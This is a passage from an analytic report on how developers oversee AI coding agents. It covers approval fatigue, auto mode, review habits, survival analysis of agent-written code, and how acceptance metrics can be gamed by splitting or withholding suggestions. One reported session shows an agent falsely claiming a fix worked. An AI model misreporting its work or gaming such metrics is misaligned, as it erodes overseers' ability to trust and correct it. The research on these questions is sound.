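An agent waits at an approval prompt until Ana responds, but edits already in the files stay there unless she undoes them. An "accept all" button lets her keep the changes in all nine files with one click, including files she never opened. With automatic approval, she doesn't see a prompt. Most agents can also commit their own work and write the commit message, so a commit doesn't show that Ana looked at the code.

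Commits and pull requests can be easier for researchers to study than inline completions, which leave no explicit trace in a project. Agents often add a line naming themselves as co-author, so outsiders can study the agents' work in public projects without a toolmaker's telemetry, as Robbes and colleagues show. However, developers can switch these lines off.

### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code used to ask all users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a rate of 97 percent.

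Most of these prompts were probably for routine commands, such as listing the files in a folder, and a user who read every prompt carefully would still approve nearly all of them. The same approval rate would be alarming if many of the commands were harmful. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more than commands. That is plausible, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan, because a safe plan may still not be what Ana wanted.

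Anthropic tested attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the program replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent among testers who had seen 50 or more prompts.

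This is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the approval rate, because everyone who approved the command made a mistake that careful reading should have prevented. But the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects, where they could lose files they needed. The drop from 17 to 5 percent may also partly reflect differences between people, since someone who clicks through prompts without reading them reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous prompt.

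An AI classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which uses this classifier, the default on several of its plans, so Claude Code no longer asks before most actions. Anthropic lets edits inside the project skip the classifier because developers can review them later in version control, which records changes to a project. Many developers therefore check code only after the agent has changed it, as Ana does with her nine files, if she reads the changes at all.

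Many users had stopped approving actions one by one before the default changed. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The 97 percent therefore covers only the remaining prompts.

Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests. The company therefore interprets quick approvals as a sign of inattention, and removing approval prompts as improving productivity. Both interpretations can be right if the prompts took time and caught few problems. But these customers chose whether to use auto mode, so the busiest developers may have adopted it first.

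### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A developer who approves fewer actions may be overseeing the agent less, or overseeing it in some other way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that experienced users change how they oversee the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, against 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.)

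Some increase is to be expected. When the agent asks permission, Ana can stop it by saying no, but when it never asks, she has to interrupt it. Suppose this were the whole explanation, and new and experienced users differed only in how often they chose automatic approval. If $a$ and $m$ are the percentages of turns that users interrupt with automatic and manual approval, and sessions of both kinds have equally many turns, then

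$$0.2a + 0.8m = 5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4a + 0.6m = 9$$

which gives $a = 21$ and $m = 1$. Users would have to interrupt 21 times as often under automatic approval. That seems too large a difference, so experienced users probably do interrupt more even when they work in the same way as beginners. They may have learned when to step in, or they may give the agent harder tasks. People who found the agent frustrating may also have given up long before their 750th session.

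Users can interrupt an agent without having read any code. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, which requires some understanding of what the agent was doing. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent, the user had already got enough help, and in another 7 percent, the user wanted to take the next step themselves.

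Developers also control the work through what they ask for. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20 percent of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and Claude wrote about 2,400 words per turn, which would take 8 to 14 minutes to read at ordinary speeds.

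Users whom Claude rated as experts in the task triggered more than twice as many actions per prompt as novices, so delegating more of the work isn't in itself a sign of ignorance. But this expertise may not include programming. Ana may know exactly how a voucher should behave and still not understand the code that implements it. Anthropic also can't tell from these sessions whether anyone went on to use the code, because that requires records that connect sessions with commits.

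### What reaches the commit

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs sessions with coding agents and links them to commits, and had chosen to make their logs public. The current version of the data, from September 2026, includes 229,000 user prompts and covers eight widely used agents, but 69 percent of the sessions come from Claude Code.

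To find out what became of the agents' code, the researchers replayed the agents' edits in order, labelling each line as the agent's or as already there. They then looked for the agent's lines in the commit and calculated

$$\text{share committed} = \frac{\text{agent's lines in the commit}}{\text{all lines the agent wrote}}$$

The denominator includes lines that the agent later replaced. Suppose Ana's agent writes 200 lines, then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones, and Ana commits 130 of the 200 lines that remain. The share is 130 / 220, or 59 percent. Baumann and colleagues also report a "survival rate", which excludes the replaced lines and would be 130 / 200, or 65 percent, in this example.

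Agents wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code in 41 percent of sessions, which the researchers call vibe coding. In another 34 percent, developers and agents both contributed, and in the remaining 25 percent developers wrote all of it, using the agent for other things, such as explaining code. The table shows what happened to the agents' lines. (The last row is what remains after the other three.)

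| Fate of the agents' lines | All sessions with agent code | Mixed authorship | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer committed them | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Agent overwrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Developer deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Developer overwrote them | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

Developers committed more of the agent's code in "vibe-coding" sessions, where they left nearly all the writing to the agent. Baumann and colleagues say this may reflect better-targeted output or less scrutiny, but they can't tell which. The way they sort sessions may also contribute to the gap. If a developer deletes an agent's function and writes her own, she commits less of the agent's code, and her own lines also take the session out of the vibe-coding group. Sessions with a lot of hand repair therefore tend to count as mixed authorship. About three points of the nine-point gap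 between the groups come from agents overwriting less of their own code in vibe-coding sessions. Agents typically overwrite their code after a user objects and asks for another attempt.

The researchers also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security flaws, on the files before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, about 3.8 times the rate for code that developers wrote themselves (0.12). The rate for mixed authorship was 0.15. These results make it less likely that developers committed more of the code because it was better, at least in terms of security.

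These rates don't show that developers read less of the code. Even the highest rate is only about one finding in 2,100 lines, and a careful reader can miss a security flaw. The rates also aren't adjusted for the kind of work, so part of the difference may come from that. A new web service has many more places where such flaws can occur than a change to a page layout.

Developers who left the writing to the agent still responded actively to its work. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, in vibe coding as much as elsewhere, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They interrupted it in another 4.5 percent. A language model assigned the pushback labels, and the researchers warn against taking such labels at face value. Users can also notice faults by paying attention to the program without reading its code.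 In one session, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it was still broken.

Users often interrupted the agent just after it had finished a plan. The action that ends planning was the last one in 14.7 percent of interrupted turns, although it accounts for only 0.1 percent of all actions. This fits the high rejection rate for plans in Anthropic's data and suggests that many developers check the plan before the agent writes code.

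The 59.4 percent figure is probably too high for agents' code in general, because sessions in which the developer commits nothing never enter the data. If one line in ten came from such sessions, the share would fall to about 53 percent. The developers are also early adopters of a new tool, and 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire's own project. The researchers could match sessions to committed lines unambiguously in only 48 percent of cases. A developer who moves the agent's code to another file may appear to have deleted it, which would make the figure too low, but this error seems small. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 had not reappeared in the commit in any form.

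The figure has also risen quickly from 44.3 percent in the first release, in April 2026. By September the number of sessions had more than tripled, the number of projects had grown from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions had fallen from 85 to 69 percent. If the April sessions supply about a third of the lines in the current data, developers committed about 67 percent of the agents' lines in the newer sessions. Agents improved during those months, but the mix of tools, projects and people also changed, and developers may have become less choosy. Vibe coding rose from under 20 percent of sessions in February to over 50 percent in recent months.

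### From pull request to merge

On a shared project, someone usually also has to merge the agent's work. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), 71.5 percent of 33,596 pull requests from five agents were merged, 21.6 percent were closed without merging, and the rest were still open.

| Agent | Share merged | Median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | under 1 hour |
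| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours |

These differences don't necessarily reflect code quality. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that developers may give Codex more clearly defined tasks and Copilot more complicated ones. The merge rate also depends on when the pull request is opened. If an agent opens one as soon as it starts work, the rate includes all its failures. If the developer looks at the result first and opens a pull request only when she likes it, the rate leaves out the work she rejects.

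*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pull requests with human-written ones across 2,860 public projects. In May 2025 the median time to merge was about 20 minutes for agents' pull requests and five hours for human ones. By early 2026 it had risen to between two and three hours for agents' pull requests and about eight hours for human ones. Time to merge includes waiting as well as reading, so it is an even rougher guide to scrutiny than time to accept.

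Over the same period, the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50 percent to about 12 percent, slightly below the rate of about 14 percent for human-written pull requests. This is the best sign that some of the checking has moved to a later stage, but the reviewer was often the person who had asked the agent for the code. The figures for unreviewed pull requests are higher in the next table because it averages over projects and over the whole period.

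| Who reviewed the merged pull request | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only its author, or the person who used the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, someone other than the author reviewed 65.5 percent of the agent-written pull requests, compared with 48 percent of the human-written ones. If the agent counts as a tool and its user as the author, that 65.5 percent drops to 25.4 percent. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible. The better choice depends on what the review is for. Ana can read the voucher code as closely as anyone, but if she misunderstood the shop's terms when she wrote the request, she is likely to approve code that makes the same mistake.

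Reviewers may also become less demanding with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and they requested changes half as often. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

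Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But reviewers usually have less to say about code they approve, so an improvement in the agents' code would produce both changes, and the researchers did not measure its quality. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of longer queues rather than slower reading. A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found that approvals rose with experience, but it did not find the lower-effort comments that the researchers had expected habituation to produce.

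Agarwal and colleagues point out that they found a trend towards more review, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues report. Both trends could be real, since projects could be reviewing more of the agents' pull requests while reviewers look at each one less closely.

### What reviewers say they understand

Developers can reject plans, interrupt the agent and report broken features without reading its code, so the review before merging is the main remaining occasion for reading it. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results of a November 2026 survey that asked about this review. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

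Eighty-two percent of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Fifty-eight percent said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11 percent said they were mostly checking that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18 percent said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

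CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't keep up, and "very confident" leaves out engineers who were only fairly confident. The survey also relied on engineers' own judgments of their understanding, which may be too high or too low. Still, engineers have little reason to exaggerate their ignorance, and the gap between 82 and 26 percent is wide. It suggests that many of the reviews on record come from people who know what the code is for but couldn't explain how all of it works. Such a reviewer could describe Ana's voucher feature accurately and still miss that a customer can spend the same voucher twice.

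## How long merged code lasts

If a reviewer misses that a customer can spend the same voucher twice, the bug enters the code of Ana's shop when she merges the pull request, and somebody may have to fix it a week or a year later. Researchers have tracked AI-written code through later commits to see how soon it changes. They can do this for months because a project's history keeps every committed change, whereas a persistence check stops after minutes.

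### Churn within two weeks

GitClear, a company that sells analyses of developers' work, warned early about rising churn, which it defines as the share of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them. Using 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023, GitClear (2024) projected that churn in 2024 would be twice its level in 2021, before AI assistants were common. Larridin, another vendor, puts the earlier level at about 3.3 percent, so doubling would bring it to about 6.6 percent.

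GitClear did not know which of these lines an AI had written. It compared the periods before and after Copilot, as *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out. GitClear's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) took its yearly figures for AI adoption from surveys by Stack Overflow and JetBrains. Churn and AI use both rose, but other changes in those years could also have raised churn. For example, if developers started committing several times a day instead of once, rewrites that used to happen before the first commit would count as churn, even if the code was no worse.

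GitClear now also gets data on AI use directly from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Its *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* uses these data to compare 2,172 developer-weeks with and without measurable AI use. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* reports that, in the company's January 2026 research, heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users and 9 times as much churn. These are amounts of code, so the churn *rate* may hardly differ between the two groups. Suppose a non-user writes 970 lines that last and 30 that churn, a churn rate of 3 percent. A heavy user with nine times the churn would have a rate of 6.5 percent if she wrote four times as many lasting lines, and 2.7 percent if she wrote ten times as many. GitClear also acknowledges that the gain in output partly reflects which developers use AI most.

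GitClear's latest study, with the toolmaker GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplicated code rose by 81 percent, and changes to code that nobody had touched for a year fell by 74 percent. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, said that churn rose "only somewhat" and that the neglect of old code surprised him more.

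### Following one line

To find out whether AI-written code in particular is short-lived, researchers need to know who wrote the lines they track. They usually identify the author from traces that agents leave in commits and pull requests. Suppose line 40 of a file in Ana's voucher feature reads `balance = balance - price`. Most of these researchers would measure the line's lifespan from when Ana merges the pull request to the first later commit that changes or deletes the line.

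Git, the program that most projects use to record their history, has a command called `git blame`, which shows the last commit to change each line of a file. Researchers can also run it in reverse, starting from the merge, to find the last commit in which Ana's line still existed. The next commit must have changed or removed it.

A cruder method is to look at line 40 again later. It fails as soon as somebody adds a line at the top of the file, because Ana's line is now line 41 and line 40 contains something else. If somebody renames the file, all its lines seem to vanish. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, checked both methods against the histories of 299 lines that one of them had read by hand. When the line-number method recorded a change, it was right only about 36 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a method that follows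 lines through moves and renames. (The better method missed about 7 percent of the real changes, partly because it can confuse identical lines in the same file.)

### Survival curves and hazard ratios

When a study ends, many lines are still unchanged, and researchers have followed some for much longer than others. Comparing the shares of changed lines would therefore favour whichever group wrote its code more recently. Survival analysis, a set of methods from medicine and engineering, avoids this bias by counting each line only for as long as researchers can observe it.

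Suppose a study tracks 100 lines of merged code. In the first month 10 of them change, so 90 percent survive. Another 20 can't be tracked any further, because their pull requests were merged only a month before the study ended. Of the remaining 70 lines, 14 change later, so 80 percent survive. The estimated share that survives the whole period is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72 percent.

Two simpler calculations give different answers. Seventy-six lines had not changed when the researchers last saw them, but reporting 76 percent would assume that the 20 lines that left would never change. Leaving those 20 out gives 56 of 80, or 70 percent, but ignores the fact that they survived the first month. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which researchers draw as a survival curve, repeats the multiplication at every time $t_i$ when a line changes:

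$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of lines still unchanged and under observation just before $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number that change at $t_i$. The estimate assumes that lines that left observation would have changed at the same rate as those that stayed.

Researchers usually compare two groups by reporting a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that a line that has lasted until now changes at the next moment, and the ratio is the hazard for agents' lines divided by the hazard for human lines. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, if 1 in 1,000 unchanged human lines changes on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 0.8 in 1,000 unchanged agent lines change that day, and a ratio of 1.5 means that 1.5 in 1,000 do.

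Agents' code lasts longer than human code if the ratio is below 1 and changes sooner if it is above 1. The effect on survival can be smaller than the ratio suggests. If those daily rates stayed the same for 180 days, about 84 percent of human lines would survive, compared with 87 percent of agents' lines at a ratio of 0.8 and 76 percent at 1.5. Studies give a 95 percent interval around the ratio. If the interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

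### Conflicting results

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) tested the idea that AI-written code is "disposable", that developers merge it quickly and soon throw it away. In the first version of the study, from January 2026, they followed 210,184 lines of code in 201 open-source projects until the end of 2025. By then, 53.9 percent of agents' lines had changed, compared with 69.3 percent of human lines, and agents' lines changed at a 16 percent lower rate over time (hazard ratio 0.84). The exception was Devin, an agent to which developers delegate whole tasks, which had 71.7 percent of its lines changed.

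These percentages are probably much too high. The January version identified each line partly by its number in the file, and Rahman and colleagues later found that tracking lines by number roughly doubled the recorded changes. In a revised version with a better method, 28.0 percent of agents' lines and 34.5 percent of human lines had changed. The hazard ratio stayed almost the same, at 0.83, but only when each pull request counted equally, regardless of length.

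The revised version also directly tests GitClear's concern, using the same two-week window for code whose author is known. Within 14 days of the merge, 12.0 percent of Devin's lines had changed, compared with 9.6 percent of human lines and 8.3 percent of lines from the other agents. The hazard ratio for all the agents together was 1.01 in those two weeks, so in these projects agents' code as a whole did not churn more than human code. However, the pull requests date from before August 2025, and both the agents and the way people use them have changed since.

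Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, based on about 110,000 pull requests. They took the first commit of each pull request and checked whether all the lines it added were still unchanged in the nearest later commit within three days, a week and three weeks. Human commits kept all their lines more often than those of any of the five agents, though the differences were small. Because the measurement starts at the first commit, some of these changes may be revisions a reviewer requested before the merge. An agent that opens a pull request with a rough draft would do badly on this measure even if the merged code never changed again.

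*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured churn by counting later commits to each pull request's most-changed file over 90 days. Pull requests from Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor had less churn than those from human developers, while those from Codex and Devin had about the same. But developers reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as human ones.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. At the end, 75.8 percent of agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6 percent of human lines. But agents' lines were younger on average, so they had less time to change. The hazard ratio, which accounts for this and compares lines only within the same project, was 1.11, meaning that agents' lines were changed at a slightly higher rate. Its interval ran from 0.85 to 1.45, so the study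 found no clear difference overall.

It did find that agents' lines were repaired more often than human lines. The hazard ratio for corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, was 1.49, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agents' lines and 2.7 percent of human lines. The relative difference is large, but the absolute difference is about 13 lines in every 1,000.

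### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

These studies differed in both projects and methods, so it was unclear which caused the disagreement. In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues applied different methods to the same code. They used the dataset from the revised *Will It Survive?*, which contains 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 projects.

They identified nine choices that every such study has to make:

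- how to follow a line
- which files to include
- whether to count lines, blocks of neighbouring lines or whole pull requests
- which edits count as changes
- how to tell why somebody made a change
- whether to compare code across all projects or only within the same one
- how to calculate the margin of error
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who changed it

They then combined several of these choices into 88 specifications, each a complete and defensible analysis. Half compared human code with code from Devin, and half with code from agents that people supervise more closely (Copilot's coding agent, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code).

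For the supervised agents, the choices changed the size of the result but rarely its direction. Forty-two of the 44 hazard ratios were below 1. Code from these agents lasted clearly longer than human code in 13 of the 22 specifications that compared code across projects and 11 of the 22 that compared it within projects, both more than chance would produce. Most of this difference comes from Copilot. At any moment, its lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same project. The intervals for the Codex, Cursor and Claude Code hazard ratios all included 1, and the Claude Code estimate is based on only 31 pull requests.

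Devin's hazard ratio was much less stable.

| How the researchers analysed Devin's code | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every line counts equally | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| The same, but including copied and generated files | 0.39 | 0.15–1.04 |
| The same, but without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87–2.34 |
| Every pull request counts equally | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Every block of neighbouring lines counts equally | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |
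| Every line counts equally, compared within the same project | 1.06 | 0.41–2.08 |

Devin's code appears to last far longer than human code when the analysis includes copied and generated files, such as outside libraries copied into a project or bundles that a program rebuilds automatically. Nearly all the lines in these files came from human pull requests, most of them from a single bundled file. Each time a program rebuilds such a file, thousands of human lines seem to change at once, though nobody has edited them.

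Devin's largest pull request added 36,537 lines, or 41.7 percent of all the Devin code in the study, and fewer than 5 percent of those lines changed. Leaving it out moves the estimate for Devin's code from slightly longer survival than human code to noticeably shorter survival. Counting lines shows how long a typical line of Devin's code lasts, while counting pull requests shows how long the code in a typical contribution lasts. Both methods are valid, but they give opposite results here, and a reader who sees only one result can't know that.

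Some recorded changes were also trivial. About 19 percent of the edits that people or programs made to a line's text changed only its spacing. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic check, and in 111 of them it changed only names, values or formatting.

### Why 500 lines may be one piece of evidence

How the researchers calculated the margin of error affected Devin's results more than almost anything else. Suppose Ben deletes a 500-line sales report that an agent wrote, because the shop no longer needs it. An analysis that treats lines as independent counts this one decision as 500 separate pieces of evidence that agents' code doesn't last. The same thing happens on a larger scale when a team rewrites everything often, or hardly ever, because its habits affect every line in the project.

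*Clustering* the errors by repository (the store that holds a project's code and history) accounts for this. It allows for lines from the same project tending to change or survive together, and bases the margin of error on how much results vary between projects. The hazard ratio stays the same, but its interval usually widens. For Devin, the interval around 0.90 runs from 0.88 to 0.91 if all the lines are treated as independent, which looks like strong evidence that Devin's code lasts longer. With clustering, it runs from 0.43 to 1.89, so Devin's code could be changing anywhere from about half as often as human code to nearly twice as often.

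When the researchers treated lines as independent, 15 of the 22 specifications comparing Devin with human developers in all projects showed Devin's code changing sooner. Only 3 did when they clustered the standard errors by repository. To test whether chance could explain those 3, they shuffled which pull requests were labeled as Devin's and repeated the analyses 500 times. About a third of the shuffles produced at least three such results.

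None of the 22 comparisons within projects showed a difference between Devin's code and human code. But only 31 projects contained both, so the comparisons could reliably detect a difference only if one kind changed about three times as fast as the other. The result therefore doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Comparing within projects is still the fairer test, because projects differ so much. In one, 17 percent of the supervised agents' lines changed, compared with 93 percent of human lines. In another, the figures were 73 percent and 1 percent.

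Rahman and colleagues also applied approximate versions of five earlier studies' methods to their own data, and found that a single choice of method could change most of the main results. For example, using Popescu and colleagues' method, they found that lines from Claude Code, Devin and Cursor changed sooner than human lines in the first three weeks, while lines from Copilot and Codex lasted longer. When they compared lines within the same project, only Copilot's still differed from human lines, and they lasted longer.

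The data has limits that better analysis can't fix. All the code had passed whatever review the project required, and since projects reject agents' pull requests more often than human ones, the agents' merged code was more heavily filtered. Some of the "human" code was partly AI-written. In a sample of 200 human pull requests, the researchers estimated that 5.5 percent showed signs of an AI tool that the original dataset had missed, and inline completions usually leave no sign.

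### Telling repairs from other changes

Repairs are better evidence of how well developers understood the code than changes in general, because a repair suggests that somebody missed a fault before the merge. But researchers have to infer from the commit whether a change was a repair. Xia and Miller did this mainly with rules about the files changed and the words in the commit message, and used a language model to classify unclear cases.

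Such rules can misclassify commits. The commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines has a message beginning "fix:", so a keyword rule counts it as a repair, though it corrected no fault in the program's behavior. Rahman and colleagues compared keyword rules and three language models with a researcher's hand labels for 618 commits. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the keyword rules scored 0.38 and the language models about 0.7, roughly the same as the agreement between two people (0.68).

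The choice of classifier reversed the direction of the result on repairs. Rahman and colleagues got a hazard ratio of 0.68 for corrective changes to agents' code using keyword rules first, and 1.37 using language models, though neither was statistically significant. After correcting for the classifiers' mistakes, they estimated that about a quarter of the commits that changed the code were repairs, for both agents' and human code. In the hand-labelled commits, repairs made up 28 percent of changes to the supervised agents' code and 21 percent of changes to human code, but this difference did not appear in the much larger set of commits without hand labels.

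This weakens the finding of extra repairs but doesn't refute it. Xia and Miller used better rules, which scored 0.94 against one researcher's labels on 100 commits, and they followed the code until May 2026. They also measured how soon repairs reach a line, which can differ between two groups even if repairs make up the same share of commits in both. Agents' code may therefore need somewhat more repair, but the excess is probably small in absolute terms.

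### Who makes the later changes

People who merge an agent's code and also maintain it will eventually have to understand some of it. Rahman and colleagues found that human developers made 87.7 percent of the 2,070 commits that changed agents' code. When an agent changed such code, it had nearly always written that code itself. Devin typically changed its own code within three days of the merge. In a sample of 20 of these commits, 14 continued the original task or a series of similar tasks, so many of Devin's early changes continued unfinished work rather than maintaining finished code.

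Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to lines written by agents and close to half of the bug fixes, much larger shares than Rahman and colleagues found. The difference is more likely due to Xia and Miller studying different projects and a later period, when developers were giving agents more of the work, than to their methods. They counted lines instead of commits, and also credited an agent if the commit named it as a co-author, but when Rahman and colleagues tried each of these methods on their own data, the agents' share stayed below 17 percent.

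Changes attributed to humans may contain code that an agent wrote. If Ana asks an agent to repair the voucher feature and commits the result under her own name, with the agent's signature switched off, the history lists only Ana as the author. She may have explained the fault to the agent precisely, or she may have pasted in a customer's complaint and merged whatever came back. In either case, the history shows that the code's owner replaced the old line, which looks like good evidence that she could change the code herself.

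### Why code stays the same

Merged code can last because it is right, because it has been abandoned, or because nobody dares to change it. Accepted suggestions can stay unedited for the same reasons. Faults can last too. A bug that lets a customer spend a voucher twice would remain until somebody noticed it, which could take years in a small shop.

Code also lasts longer in parts of a project that people seldom revisit. In the re-analysis, lines in test files and newly created files had a hazard about 40 percent lower than other lines, and the supervised agents had written more of both. This explains only part of their advantage. When Rahman and Shihab adjusted for each file's type and history in their revised version, the difference between agents and human developers shrank by about a quarter.

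Rahman and Shihab caution that code that survives isn't necessarily robust, partly because developers tend not to edit code they did not write. An agent's code may have no human author who remembers why each line is there. A developer who needs a variation may have the agent write a second version, which leaves every line of the first in place.

GitClear's latest figures are consistent with developers neglecting old code, since duplication has risen while changes to old code have fallen. Such neglect would look like an improvement on a survival curve, because old lines would last longer. However, the figures are only suggestive. If GitClear measures changes to old code as a share of all changes, a large increase in new code would lower that share even if developers maintained old code as much as before.

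Early changes are just as ambiguous. A week after merging the voucher feature, Ana might add a minimum order value and edit six of the agent's lines by hand. Doing that correctly would be fairly good evidence that she understands those lines. But the survival curve would look the same if she had edited them to fix a bug that let customers spend vouchers twice.

Xia and Miller calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects, comparing agents' lines with human lines. The ratio was about 6 percent higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project had merged without any review. A faster pace of change across a whole project should not produce this pattern by itself, because human lines would change faster too. Reviewers may therefore be catching faults in agents' code that would otherwise need attention later. But the evidence is thin, since the interval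 only just excludes no effect, and the six project characteristics the researchers examined together explained only 6 percent of the variation between projects. The measure also records only whether a review took place, not how thorough it was.

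## What happens when acceptance and persistence become targets

Once a company trains a model to raise acceptance or persistence, or judges its staff by either measure, that measure can rise without the tool becoming more helpful. Ziegler and colleagues recommended the acceptance rate in a 2022 paper, but they also warned there that a toolmaker could probably raise it by cutting every suggestion in half and offering the two halves one after the other.

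### One suggestion cut in two

Suppose Ana's assistant had split each suggestion in half on the morning when it showed her 300 suggestions and she accepted 90. She accepts both halves of those 90, for 180 acceptances. She ignores the first half of the other 210, so their second halves never appear. The assistant has now shown 390 suggestions, and her acceptance rate has risen from 30 to 46 percent. She ends up with the same code but has pressed Tab 90 more times.

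If a toolmaker cuts suggestions with an acceptance rate of $p$ into $k$ pieces, the same reasoning gives a new rate of

$$\frac{kp}{1 + (k-1)p}$$

If the tool splits each suggestion into ten pieces, Ana's acceptance rate rises from 30 percent to 81 percent. The real figure might be higher, because she might also accept the beginning of a suggestion that goes wrong later.

A tool can come to favour short suggestions without its makers intending it. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar and colleagues suspected that a system choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance would drift towards fragments, since the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole of it. To test this, they trained a model on Copilot logs to estimate the chance of acceptance from the suggestion and the code before it. They then used the model to rate every possible beginning of the known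 solutions to 164 short Python problems, from the first token to the complete code. Because all of these beginnings were correct, differences in correctness could not explain a preference for short ones.

When the prompt contained only the problem description, the model's ratings did not clearly favor any length. When it also contained the first one to three lines of the solution, the top-rated beginning fell in the shortest fifth for more than 60 of the 164 problems, compared with about 33 if length made no difference. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short, so the training data could explain some of the bias.

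### Staying silent unless acceptance is likely

A toolmaker can also raise the acceptance rate by withholding suggestions. In 2025, Cursor trained its completion model, Tab, to do this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that receive a high reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* using a simplified reward. The model receives 0.75 for a suggestion the developer accepts, −0.25 for one the developer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing.

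To see what this does, let $t$ be the threshold the company wants, here 0.25. An acceptance earns $1-t$ and a rejection earns $-t$. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$$

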